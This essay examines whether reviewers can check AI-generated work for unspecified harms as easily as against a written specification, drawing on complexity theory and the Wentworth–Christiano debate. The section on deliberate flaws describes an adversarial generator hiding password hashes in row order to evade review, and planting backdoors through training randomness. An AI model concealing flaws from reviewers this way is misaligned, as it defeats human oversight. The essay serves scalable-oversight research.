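# Checking AI Outputs for Unspecified Harms and Against a Known Specification

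## Checking for a known property and checking for any harm

A reviewer may check whether a piece of work has a property that somebody has written down, or whether it will do serious harm of any kind. Engineers, auditors and regulators have long done both kinds of check, but the difference matters more now that AI systems produce so much of the work that needs checking. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume could overwhelm human oversight long before the outputs become too hard for experts to understand. Fortune (2026) reports that code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once AI had sped up the writing, and that the company turned to a team of instances of Claude, its own model, to do the reviewing.

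Suppose a company asks an AI system for a function that exports its payroll by reading employees' records from a database and writing a file with each person's pay for the month. One requirement is that the totals match the ledger. A reviewer can test that in seconds by running the function on last month's records and comparing two numbers. Another requirement is that the function does no serious harm, and no single run or comparison settles that. In this case the totals match the ledger, but each time the function reads an employee's record, it copies the whole record into a log file, including the hash of the employee's password. A hash is a scrambled form of the password that nobody can directly unscramble, but anyone who has it can scramble likely passwords in the same way and look for a match.

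The AI system in this example is the *generator*, the person or AI system that produces an output. The *reviewer* is the person or AI system that decides whether anyone may use it. A *specification* states the properties an output must have, precisely enough that the reviewer can test each one. It could include "the totals match the ledger" but not "no serious harm" as it stands. A *specified check* is a review for one or more properties named in advance. An *open check* is a review for any serious harm, with no property named. A *hazard* is a way an output could cause harm, such as putting password hashes where too many people can read them.

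Once somebody names the payroll fault, finding it is fairly routine. Writing secrets to a log has had an entry, *CWE-532*, in a public catalogue of software weaknesses since 2006. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the catalogue, rates automated static analysis as highly effective at detecting this weakness, but notes that it finds only some instances. A static analysis tool examines code without running it. It models how data move through the program and searches for paths from a source, where data come in, to a sink, where they leave for an outside component. In the payroll function, the source is the password column and the sink is the call that writes to the log, but somebody still has to tell the tool which data count as secret.

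Real companies have made worse versions of this mistake. In 2018 a bug at Twitter wrote passwords to an internal log before the hashing had finished, and the company asked its more than 300 million users to change them, according to *Twitter urges users to change 'unmasked' passwords* (2018). The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta's Irish subsidiary €91 million after an inquiry into passwords that the company had inadvertently stored unencrypted on its internal systems. Both lapses came to light more than ten years after the catalogue entry appeared, so publishing an entry does not guarantee that anyone tests for the hazard, or tests for it well.

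This section examines the intuition that checking work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, stated it as "evaluation is easier than generation" in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. His plan depended on it, because AI systems would do most of the research on making AI safe and people would focus on judging that research. If judging is easier than doing, people with AI assistance keep an advantage over an AI generator of similar ability, and they can use it to train AI systems on harder and harder tasks. Researchers call the wider problem *scalable oversight*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the question of whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even where the overseer could not reproduce the system's reasoning. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026)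 starts from the worry that people may lose the ability to verify efficiently whether AI outputs are accurate. Accuracy is a specific property that reviewers can be told to check, but a plan that relies on reviewers to keep harmful outputs out of use also needs the stronger claim that checking is easier when nobody has told them what to look for.

### What the reviewer knows in advance

How hard it is to check the payroll function depends a good deal on what the reviewer knows to look for. If a colleague has asked whether the function writes secrets to a log, the reviewer is checking a *named property* and can answer by reading the few lines that write to the log.

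The reviewer could instead work from a *hazard list*, a written set of hazards with a test for each. Secrets in logs might be one of 200 entries, and the reviewer isn't told which of them, if any, the function contains. The work could take up to 200 times as long, and a tired reviewer may skimp on it. But it is finite, and a failed test identifies the fault.

The last situation is the same except that the list omits secrets in logs, leaving 199 entries. Every test passes, so the reviewer sees the same results that a harmless function would have given and approves the function.

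A little notation makes the gap plain. For a hazard h, let h(x) be true when the output x contains it. With a named property the reviewer works out h(x) for a single h. With a list L = {h₁, …, hₙ} the reviewer works out

h₁(x) or h₂(x) or … or hₙ(x)

and rejects the output if any term is true. The open check concerns a larger set H, all the ways in which x could cause serious harm, and nobody has written H down. "No hazard in L" implies "no hazard in H" only if L already contains every hazard that x might have, and passing n tests gives the reviewer next to no evidence that it does.

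An *unknown unknown* is a hazard that the reviewer has not thought of, and so does not know is missing from the list. The term applies only when the list is incomplete. A reviewer who has the full list of 200 may not know what is wrong with the function either, but knows which questions to ask. People in US defence procurement were using the phrase by the late 1960s, and Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, made it famous at a news briefing in February 2002.

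Whether a harm is an unknown unknown always depends on the reviewer. Anyone who has read the catalogue knows about logged secrets, and a reviewer who doesn't know about them just needs a better list. A hazard that nobody has described is harder to check for because no list includes it. But reviewers can also find harms without a list. Someone reading the payroll code may stop at the logging line because it looks odd, and immediately recognise the harm. How often this happens is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about open checks is over the answer.

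### Why an open check can fail

An open check can go wrong for at least three reasons, which discussions of the subject often run together.

The check may need *too much computation*, even when the property is clear and the reviewer has every relevant fact. Suppose the payroll function has 60 yes-or-no settings and leaks data under just one combination of them. There are 2⁶⁰ combinations, a little over 10¹⁸, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 36,000 years. A cleverer method might not have to try them all, and computer scientists study which problems allow such methods under names such as P and NP. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 forum post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the purer example of counting the assignments that make a logical formula true. Trying every assignment and keeping a tally is an easy procedure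 to write down, but it is very slow.

The problem may also be *missing information*. The payroll code does not show who can read the log. The hashes are probably a minor problem if the log sits on a locked machine that wipes it every hour, but a serious one if the company sends its logs to an outside contractor. A faster computer does not help, because the output does not contain that fact. Another comment under Wentworth's post makes the same point about a biology paper. A reader can look for signs of invented data or misused statistics, but often cannot tell from the paper alone whether the result is right. An unknown unknown seems best understood as an unusual case of missing information. The reviewer of the payroll function may have the harmful line on the screen but not know what question to ask about it.

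There may also be no agreed idea of what counts as harm. One of the commenters gives the example of someone who wants to know which refrigerator is best for them by their own long-term values. Unlimited computing power would not give them the answer, because they cannot write down the function that scores a refrigerator. Philosophers have had much the same difficulty with harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley's verdict that the notion is a "Frankensteinian jumble", then offers a definition meant to repair it. Under this definition, an event harms someone when it causes an outcome whose utility, meaning its value to that person, is lower than a default utility. The default can vary with the context, and people can disagree about it.

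Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans and is more accurate overall than human doctors. It overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with the outcome under a human doctor, who would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with the other outcomes possible under that policy. The two sides may agree on the facts and still disagree about which default outcome to compare the death with.

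The payroll function raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the company's old export function wrote the passwords themselves to the log, the new one is an improvement, and whether it is harmful depends on whether the default is the old function or a log with no secrets in it. If nobody opens the log, no employee ends up worse off, and the reviewer has to decide whether exposing people to a risk is already a harm. The reviewer may also have to combine harms to different people. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) notes that simply summing harm over individuals assumes that one person's unit of harm should count the same as another's. A reviewer who weighs a slight risk to 5,000 employees against a month's missing pay for one of them has to make a similar assumption.

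These failures call for different remedies. More computing power helps with the first, as does a shortcut such as a proof that the reviewer can check quickly. Access to records and people helps with missing information. Someone with the authority to choose a default has to settle disagreements about harm, because reviewing skill can't.

### Accidental and deliberate flaws

The argument so far holds regardless of why the hashes are in the log. They are most likely there by accident. The generator probably added a line to help with debugging and logged the whole record because that was the shortest way to write it. Bodkin and colleagues list ordinary sources of accidental flaws in AI-written work, including misunderstood requirements and requirements that were wrong from the start because the person who wrote them left out necessary context. Where such flaws occur has no particular connection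 with the reviewer's habits, so a check that caught most of them in the past will probably catch most of them next time.

An adversarial generator will put its flaw where the reviewer does not look. A list of tests that catches 99% of accidental flaws may catch none of the deliberate ones if the generator has seen the list, since it can use only flaws that the tests miss. It might hide the hashes in the order of the rows in the export file rather than in a logging line, which a standard tool can find. The order of 1,000 rows can carry about 8,500 bits, enough for some thirty hashes of 256 bits each, and the totals would still match the ledger. Leike gives an example from AI research in which someone who controls only the randomness used in training a model can plant a backdoor in it. An evaluator who does not know of this trick will miss an important flaw in the training code. He accepts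 that adversarial outputs may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. When code may contain a trap, and a reviewer therefore cannot safely run it, he thinks that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

The generator can also mislead a reviewer without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it. For example, a comment in the payroll code saying "full record kept for audit" might be true and still make the reviewer less suspicious.

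Even when a generator has no intent to deceive, the flaws that survive review will tend to gather in the reviewer's blind spots, much as deliberate ones would. A comment under the forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting strategies because they look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar worry about training. It argues that an AI agent that learns from systematically flawed human judgements will make its own mistakes, which may not resemble the human errors that reviewers are used to spotting. Detection rates for accidental flaws are therefore an unreliable guide to how well reviewers will catch a generator's flaws, even when nobody suspects it of malice.

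### What the different kinds of evidence could show

Complexity theory can prove how much computation checking an answer takes compared with producing one, but only for problems that someone has stated exactly. Arguments from everyday life, about buying goods or hiring people, also cover problems that nobody can state exactly, but they suffer from a selection effect, because a buyer who failed to notice a defect will not offer the purchase as an example of failed checking. Work on hazard lists can establish what a list would need for a clean result to mean "harmless", and whether anyone could measure the list's *coverage*, the share of harmful outputs whose hazard is on it. This work also bears on the opposite strategy of listing what an output may do and rejecting everything else.

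Experiments come closer to the payroll reviewer's situation. If researchers give the same flawed material to two groups and tell only one of them what to look for, the difference in detection measures how much naming the hazard helps. The same design works with AI reviewers and with *critics*, which are people or AI systems that point to a specific alleged flaw for a judge to assess. Such experiments should also count *false alarms*, harmless outputs that a check rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything never misses a flaw. Experimenters add *planted flaws* to the material so that they can score the results. The main weakness of these experiments is that experimenters can plant only flaws they have thought of.

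In an audit with a planted behaviour, one team trains an AI model to have a hidden tendency, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. This is probably as close as an experiment can get to checking for unspecified harms that are concealed, although the auditors have an advantage over a reviewer in ordinary work because they know there is something to find.

Harms that went undiscovered until after release are the only evidence of hazards that no reviewer or experimenter had in mind. They are real, and nobody selected them to suit a test. But a record of them can't be used to calculate what share of dangerous outputs reviewers miss, because it leaves out the outputs that reviewers stopped and those still in use whose dangers nobody has noticed.

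## What complexity theory says about checking and producing

The most exact form of the idea that checking is easier than producing comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. People who apply the idea to AI often start from puzzles that the theory covers. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, where solving the grid means trying many candidates but checking a finished one is trivial. He thinks this asymmetry is becoming one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works on a wide range of tasks. He also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. But while the rules of Sudoku fit in a sentence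 and cover every possible mistake, software can work properly and still do harm, as the payroll function that copies password hashes into a log does.

### P, NP and certificates

Suppose an accountant has six unpaid expense claims, for £12, £19, £27, £34, £46 and £58, and a bank statement showing one payment of £111 with no reference. The accountant wants to know whether some of the claims add up to exactly £111. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose from six claims, including choosing none, and the accountant may have to try most of them. But if a colleague suggests the claims for £19, £34 and £58, the accountant can confirm the total with two additions. The colleague's list is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a reviewer confirm an answer quickly. With 100 claims there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, more than 10³⁰, but checking a suggested one still takes at most 99 additions.

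Computer scientists call this problem subset sum. They usually count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³, and they say that such a method runs in *polynomial time*. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that some method answers in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a reviewer can check in polynomial time. In symbols, a question is in NP if there is a fast test V such that

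the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ there is a short w with V(x, w) = 1

where "short" means that the length of w is at most polynomial in the length of x.

Every question in P is also in NP, because the reviewer can ignore the certificate and work out the answer directly. Most computer scientists expect that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some questions have certificates that are quick to check even though no method always answers those questions quickly. Subset sum, which belongs to a family of problems called *NP-complete*, would be one of them. Scott Aaronson explains in *P vs. NP for Dummies* that NP-complete problems are all re-encodings of each other, so a fast method for any one would give fast methods for the rest.

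The certificates so far have all been for "yes" answers. Suppose the payment had been £100. No selection of the six claims adds up to £100, but the accountant can't prove this by pointing to a selection. One proof goes by cases. The £46 and £58 claims together exceed £100. With only the £58 claim, the four smaller ones would have to supply £42, and with only the £46 claim they would have to supply £54. With neither, they would have to supply all £100, but they total only £92. Checking the sixteen sums that the four smaller claims can make shows that neither 42 nor 54 is among them. This proof is the original search with some shortcuts. A few cases do have a one-line proof, for example when every claim is an even number of pounds and the payment is odd. Nobody knows a kind of proof that stays short for every set of claims.

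The class *coNP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has a certificate, whereas NP requires one for every "yes". "Is it true that no selection adds up to £100?" belongs to coNP because a single selection that adds up to £100 proves the answer is "no".

### The halting example

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth thinks people rely too much on P and NP when they conclude that checking is easier than producing. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conclusion is therefore only that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy, which he calls a rather less impressive claim.

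He adds an example in which checking is harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that halts, or eventually stops running, since a program that prints one word and ends will do. But no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Alan Turing proved a version of this in 1936. Suppose a program D could always tell whether a program halts. Somebody could then write a program that runs D on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if D's answer is "halts" and stopping if D's answer is "loops forever". D gives the wrong answer about that program, so D cannot exist. A faster computer would not remove this limit. In *NPC SAT-type Problems*, a set of university slides, Gasarch contrasts this with satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. A computer can always solve satisfiability by trying every assignment, and the only doubt is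 whether it can do so in reasonable time.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy defends the usual reading of P ≠ NP. She argues that complexity classes sort questions, and that a question does not come with a fixed form of proof. If the reviewer is free to choose the form, checking can never be harder than producing, because the reviewer can always ask for an empty proof and run the generator's own search instead. P ≠ NP adds that for some questions checking is feasible and producing isn't. Her argument is correct, but it guarantees only that checking is no harder than producing, and both may be infeasible.

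Other commenters object that the halting result is about the wrong task, because a reviewer has one output to judge and does not need a method that works for all possible programs. For any single program, the question even has a trivially computable answer, since either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" is correct. But the reviewer still doesn't know which of the two to run. And when the output is itself a program, the reviewer still has many cases to consider, because the payroll function has to behave well on every set of records the company will ever give it.

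A better reply, to my mind the one most of the thread depends on, concerns what the generator hands over.

Somebody who writes a program that halts usually knows why it halts, and can supply the reason along with the program. The reviewer then only has to check a proof, which is routine. One commenter gives the example of multiplying two primes, which is easy, although someone who receives only the product has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. A reviewer given only 10,403 has to search for divisors, but one who is also given 101 and 103 can multiply them and confirm that both are prime, for which fast methods exist. An engineering version of this is called proof-carrying code. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, runs small programs from outside the kernel and must first make sure that they will finish. farnz (2018), in *Halting problem*, a comment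 on the news site LWN, suggests attaching a simple proof to each program for the kernel to check.

If no proof comes, or the proof is too hard to follow, the reviewer can send the work back. One commenter compares the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. A reviewer who wanted a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic could likewise say "try again". Even a crude rule, such as accepting only programs with no loops or recursive calls, would let through many programs that certainly halt. It would also wrongly reject many others, because most useful programs contain loops.

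### When the generator is an adversary

Asking again works when the reviewer can tell that a case is unclear. The counter-reply in the thread is that an adversarial generator searches for outputs that seem clear but are not, and that fool both the test and the person who decides whether the test was good enough. On this view, the halting example matters because of the words "for every input". An adversary chooses the input, so the reviewer has to be ready for all of them.

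The commenter with the sand pile accepts that a defender must spread effort over everything an attacker might use, while the attacker can concentrate on one place. But the commenter argues that the same asymmetry can help the defender. It may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw, but quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. A second AI system could look for flaws and a person could judge its claims. The commenter looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out.

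An opponent in the thread answers that people would mostly miss flaws that are hard to confirm, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. The reply is that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software an attacker can settle a disputed claim by carrying out the attack. This seems right for software, but nobody could safely settle a claim about a power grid plan, for example, in that way.

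Another commenter raises a problem that is probably more serious. Suppose an AI system points out a flaw, the programmers fix it, and the cycle repeats. However many times this happens, the reviewer has confirmed only that each reported flaw was real, never that no flaws remain.

### Unsafe and safe outputs

A formal version of the open check makes the difference exact. Let x be an output, h a hazard and w a piece of evidence, and let R(x, h, w) mean that w shows that x has hazard h. For the payroll function, h could be "password hashes reach a log" and w the path through the code from the password column to the line that writes the log. Then

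x is unsafe ⇔ there are an h and a w such that R(x, h, w)

x is safe ⇔ for every h and every w, not R(x, h, w)

If R is computable in polynomial time, and h and w are short compared with x in the sense used above, then "x is unsafe" is in NP, with the pair (h, w) as the certificate. "x is safe" is therefore in coNP.

A colleague who finds the logging line can give the reviewer h and w, and the reviewer can confirm the hazard by following the path. Nothing else about the function could overturn that finding. A colleague who searches for a week and finds nothing has ruled out only the pairs tried, but the function is safe only if every possible pair fails. The failed search can still count as evidence if the reviewer knows how good the search is. Suppose one function in ten is unsafe, and the search finds 90% of the unsafe ones and raises no false alarms. After a clean search, the chance that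 the function is unsafe falls from 10% to about 1%. But this calculation depends on knowing the 90% detection rate, which nobody can measure directly for hazards that nobody has thought of.

Naming the hazard fixes h and leaves only w to find. Picking one entry from a list of 200 takes eight bits of information. By contrast, there are about 10⁵⁷ strings of forty letters and spaces. Nearly all are gibberish, but a short description of the relevant hazard may be among them. Even with h fixed, finding w can be hard, for example if the function leaks data under only one combination of its 60 settings. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato study a related contrast for software in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. In their terms, verification checks a given assertion about a program, while analysis has to find assertions that hold. They prove a precise form of the popular belief that analysis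 is harder. However, their model starts from a defined domain of possible assertions, so the kind of thing to look for is known in advance.

Wei Dai applied similar classes to AI safety in comments under *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019), a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He suggested that confirming that an alleged flaw in an AI design is real corresponds to P, and that finding out whether the design has any flaw corresponds to NP or coNP. He compared this with cryptography, where a single researcher can prove a cipher is broken by demonstrating an attack, but no similar demonstration can prove that a cipher is secure, so people come to trust one because many capable attackers have failed to break it. Some ciphers have security proofs, but these show only that breaking the cipher is as hard as some other problem, such as factoring, which people believe is hard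 because nobody has found a fast method.

Designing a safe system belongs one level higher, in the class Σ₂ᵖ, because the designer must find an x that does the job and for which every pair (h, w) fails. Σ₂ᵖ contains coNP, so in general producing a safe output is at least as hard as checking one, which is consistent with the slogan. But the reviewer may still be unable to do the check.

Whether NP equals coNP affects how far reviewers can rely on generators to supply proofs. If the two classes were equal, then whenever R met the conditions above, every safe output would have a short proof of its safety that a reviewer could check quickly. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ. If they do, then for some relations R, no form of proof gives every safe output a short proof. Some safe outputs would still have one, like the even claims and the odd payment. A reviewer who accepts only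 outputs with short proofs loses the rest, and how much that matters depends on whether the useful outputs are among them. Debate between AI systems is an attempt to settle questions beyond NP by having two systems argue in front of a judge.

The condition that w be short can also fail. A commenter under Wentworth's post suggests that checking a plan for a hidden message is closer to coNP than to NP. The commenter adds that checking whether a sequence of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world may be closer to PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The evidence for such a strategy might have to include a response to everything other people could do about it, and a full table of responses would be too long for anyone to read.

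### When nobody has defined R

So far R has been a procedure that somebody could write down and run. For an unspecified harm, nobody has written R down. Without it, the questions "is x unsafe?" and "is x safe?" are not stated exactly enough to belong to NP, coNP or any other complexity class, which sort questions by how much computation they require. The refrigerator buyer in the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is in the same position.

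In his post, Christiano imagines a magic box that takes any program for scoring inputs of n bits and returns the highest-scoring input, using only n times the computation needed to score one. Trying every input would take 2ⁿ times the computation. He says in the comments that with such a box, anyone who can test whether an AI model behaves badly on a given input can search for an input on which it does. The box would also make the open check fast, since a programmer could give it R and use it to search for an h and a w. Another commenter, Ofer, doubts that anyone will be able to write the testing program, and Christiano replies that the hope is that someone can. More computing power can't replace that program. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, still treats it as a separate requirement. Its research plan includes a mathematically well-defined function that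 scores how good a model's outputs are, and allows the function to be slow and impractical.

A reviewer using a hazard list L has in effect defined a smaller relation, R_L. Every result above applies to R_L, but even a perfect proof of safety under R_L covers only the hazards on the list. If R depends on facts outside x, such as who can read the log, adding those facts to the input fixes the definition, but only if someone knows which facts to add.

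A person's judgement can stand in for a written definition of R, so that R(x, h, w) means that a careful person who sees h and w agrees that x would do serious harm. Dai credits Christiano and his co-authors with introducing human analogues of complexity classes, which rest on a similar idea. Much of the theory then applies again, and the approach fits the observation that people often recognise a harm they could not have defined. But the results now concern what people would agree is harmful. A misleading w could persuade them that a harmless output is dangerous, and a real harm might have no short w that would convince them. Somebody also has to come up with h before there is anything to judge.

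### Recent limit theorems

Two papers from 2026 claim general limits on checking AI systems. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that no procedure for certifying an AI system as aligned can have three properties at once:

- *Soundness*: every system that receives the certificate has an alignment score of at least 1 − δ, for some stated tolerance δ.
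- *Generality*: every system with such a score receives the certificate, which covers all possible inputs.
- *Tractability*: the procedure finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system.

According to Agarwal, a check can combine any two of soundness, generality and tractability. A procedure that works through every region of a neural network's behaviour can be sound and general, but the number of regions may grow exponentially. A sound check can be tractable if the network has a fixed size and the range of inputs is limited. A learned score that stands in for alignment applies to everything and runs quickly, but it will approve some bad systems.

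The broad picture is plausible, and parts of it follow from older results. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. The new argument is weaker than its presentation as a theorem suggests. The paper claims that two systems can give identical outputs on every possible input and still differ in alignment, but its evidence includes work on systems that behave alike during training and differently afterwards, which do not give identical outputs on every input. Elsewhere the paper assumes that alignment depends only on what a system computes, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The limit on finite testing is also close to an assumption, since the paper stipulates that for any finite set of test inputs, two systems exist that agree on all of them and differ in alignment.

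Agarwal also assumes a definition of the alignment score for the sake of argument, while maintaining that none exists. The trilemma therefore concerns the difficulties that would remain even with a definition. It applies to guarantees about whole systems on unlimited inputs, and Agarwal says that bounded and probabilistic assurance remain possible.

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, in the worst case, no efficient filter outside a language model can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones. However, they note that filtering outputs is trivial wherever harm is easy to judge.

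### Worst cases and typical cases

Results of this kind concern the worst case. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023) stresses that this describes the hardest instances, not the ones people happen to meet. In subset sum, for example, suppose the accountant has 100 claims in whole pounds, none above £1,000. A program can go through the claims one at a time and mark every total it can reach so far. With 100 claims and at most 100,000 totals, this needs about ten million simple steps, which take a computer well under a second. The program gives a definite answer whether or not some of the claims add up to the target. The method becomes impractical only when the amounts have so many digits that there are too many totals to mark, which doesn't happen with expense claims.

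Something similar has happened with satisfiability, which some programmers call "basically solved", though the title of the Halfspace article contradicts them. A comment on *rethinking hueristica* (2024), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, lists several lines of research that together explain much of why methods succeed or fail in practice on problems that look hard in theory. These include average-case complexity, approximation and the study of structure that makes particular instances easier. So a proof that some outputs cannot be checked quickly is no reason to think that the payroll function is one of them. Ordinary code tends to have plenty of structure, partly because the people who write it need to understand it.

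Typical cases are the better guide to accidental flaws, but the worst case matters more for deliberate ones because a hard instance can take little computation to make. For example, an ordinary computer can find two suitable 300-digit primes and multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no published method can recover them from the product with today's computers.

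## The dispute over ordinary cases of delegated work

Most delegated work comes with no certificate and no exact statement of what would count as a mistake. People still buy appliances, hire builders and rely on scientific papers, and on the whole they benefit. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, take this as evidence that checking is easier than producing even where complexity theory doesn't apply. Paul Christiano is probably the best-known defender of this view, while John Wentworth thinks everyday experience suggests the opposite.

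### What buyers notice

Christiano's case rests on people's ability to recognise things they couldn't produce. In a 2022 forum exchange, he says it is easier to recognise a good cipher than to design one, and easier to recognise an attack on a cipher than to invent one. He thinks this holds even though people often make mistakes. Commenters who side with him under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* give everyday examples. Someone can tell that a pepper grinder grinds pepper, or that a water bottle doesn't leak, without knowing how to make either. One commenter says that relying on other people's work in this way is much of what makes civilisation possible.

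Wentworth, by contrast, expects that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. In his example, he tilts his head without thinking to see a badly placed screen. His neck hurts much later, and it takes some work to trace the pain to the screen. A manufacturer gains nothing by fixing a fault that doesn't affect what people buy. Wentworth accepts that every product has some easily checked properties that people can safely delegate, but he says these rarely include everything that matters to the buyer.

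Wentworth thinks they disagree because Christiano believes that checking is generally easy, a belief Wentworth considers almost certainly wrong. Alignment researcher Mark Xu replies that Christiano doesn't believe this, and that Christiano thinks hiring is difficult because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at a job. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, points out that "verification is easier than generation" compares the difficulty of two tasks, while Wentworth's examples of household goods are evidence against a separate claim, that verification is easy.

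Impressions of household goods probably can't settle much. One commenter reports that looking into popular products mostly turns up clever features they hadn't appreciated.

### The single-hose air conditioner

The two sides examined one product closely, a portable air conditioner. In April 2022, Wentworth sorted Amazon's air conditioners by customer rating, as he describes in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*. This was the top new one, with 4.7 stars out of 5. It had one hose running to the window, which he considered a serious design fault.

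A portable air conditioner has to move heat out of the room it stands in. A two-hose model draws in outdoor air through one hose, heats it and blows it out through the other, so indoor and outdoor air do not mix. A one-hose model uses air from the room. It cools some of that air and returns it, and it heats the rest and blows it out of the window. Warm outdoor air then seeps in through gaps in the building to replace the lost air, which engineers call infiltration.

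Wentworth found no review that mentioned the problem. Owners felt cold air in front of the machine and did not blame it for heat elsewhere in the house. He called the design "stupidly inefficient" and argued that buyers who understood it would pay for a second hose.

Christiano agreed that two hoses work better, but disagreed about how much. Each unit of air that leaves carries out heat in proportion to the difference between the exhaust and indoor temperatures. The air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. So, roughly,

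share of cooling lost = (outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor)

With 90°F (32°C) outdoors, 80°F (27°C) indoors and exhaust at 130°F (54°C), the loss is 10/50, or 20%. Christiano put the real figure at 25–30% and thought many buyers would reasonably accept that for an easier set-up. He also cited the official US energy ratings, which count infiltration, and tests in which the review site Wirecutter ran one machine with one hose and then with two, and found little difference.

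Wentworth then looked at how the ratings work. The US Department of Energy assumes 80°F indoors and gives 20% of the weight to results for a 95°F (35°C) day and 80% to results for an 83°F (28°C) day, so most of the rating comes from conditions in which it is only 3°F warmer outside than inside. With the same exhaust temperature, Christiano's formula gives a loss of 30% on the hot day and 6% on the mild one, for a weighted average of about 11%.

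Comments under *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* quote an exchange from when the department was writing the rule. The manufacturer De' Longhi objected that counting infiltration would push single-hose machines off the market. The department answered that its revised test conditions were more moderate and would reduce the effect. Wentworth concluded that manufacturers knew about the fault and that the rating hid it. Christiano agreed that the test was too generous, since a difference of about 10°F seemed more realistic to him, but he pointed out that the department had noticed infiltration and decided to count it. He seems right that the department did not miss the problem. It had named infiltration, which was an unknown unknown for many shoppers, but it could still choose test conditions that made infiltration look minor.

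The Wirecutter comparison was weaker evidence. According to *Preregistration*, in which Wentworth announced his own test, the site had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. It could easily have missed warm air seeping in elsewhere.

For his test, Wentworth fitted a cardboard second hose to a one-hose machine he already owned. He planned to measure how much cooler his room became than the air outside, and expected the gap to be about twice as large with two hoses. He was about 90% confident that it would be at least 50% larger. In a comment under *Preregistration*, Christiano predicted 33–43%.

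Both were wrong. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth reports a gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures of 20.6°F with one hose and 22.7°F with two on the low fan setting, a 10% improvement. On the high setting, the gaps were 18.7°F and 22.2°F, a 19% improvement. However, the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors with the machine off, so the machine did not cause most of the gap. Subtracting 13.1°F from the high-fan figures leaves 5.6°F and 9.1°F, which makes two hoses 63% better. Wentworth compared indoor temperatures instead, because it had cooled outside by the time he tested with the machine off. On that measure, the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and 5.1°F with two, which is close to his original guess. He warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he had not planned in advance.

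Christiano later summarised the dispute, and Wentworth endorsed the summary. Their best estimate on paper was that a single-hose air conditioner loses about 40% of its cooling when it cools a room from 85°F to 70°F, so a second hose would give about two-thirds more cooling. Christiano's estimate of the loss doubled because the exhaust was cooler than he had assumed, halved because about half the air blown out would have leaked out of the house anyway, and then rose by half because the humid air coming in had to be dried. He thought the home test was too noisy to settle the matter.

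Another commenter had pointed out the leakage effect. Christiano said he should have been able to notice it but hadn't, although it took very little specialist knowledge to appreciate once someone had raised it. He connected this with his view that verification is easier than generation. This example shows how easily people can confirm a point that someone else has found, but a reviewer doing an open check may have nobody to raise it.

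It is still unclear whether buyers are making a mistake. A spare hose costs about $20 and the machine $300–500, so Wentworth thinks a second hose is obviously worth the money. A commenter who had shipped products objected that engineers face limits on packaging, parts and prices that outsiders don't see, and noted that one hose had cooled the test room to about 66°F (19°C), colder than many people want. The product-testing site RTINGS, in its *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review*, says that machine's two hoses give it an advantage on paper, but rates its performance and that of a Black+Decker rival as similarly mediocre.

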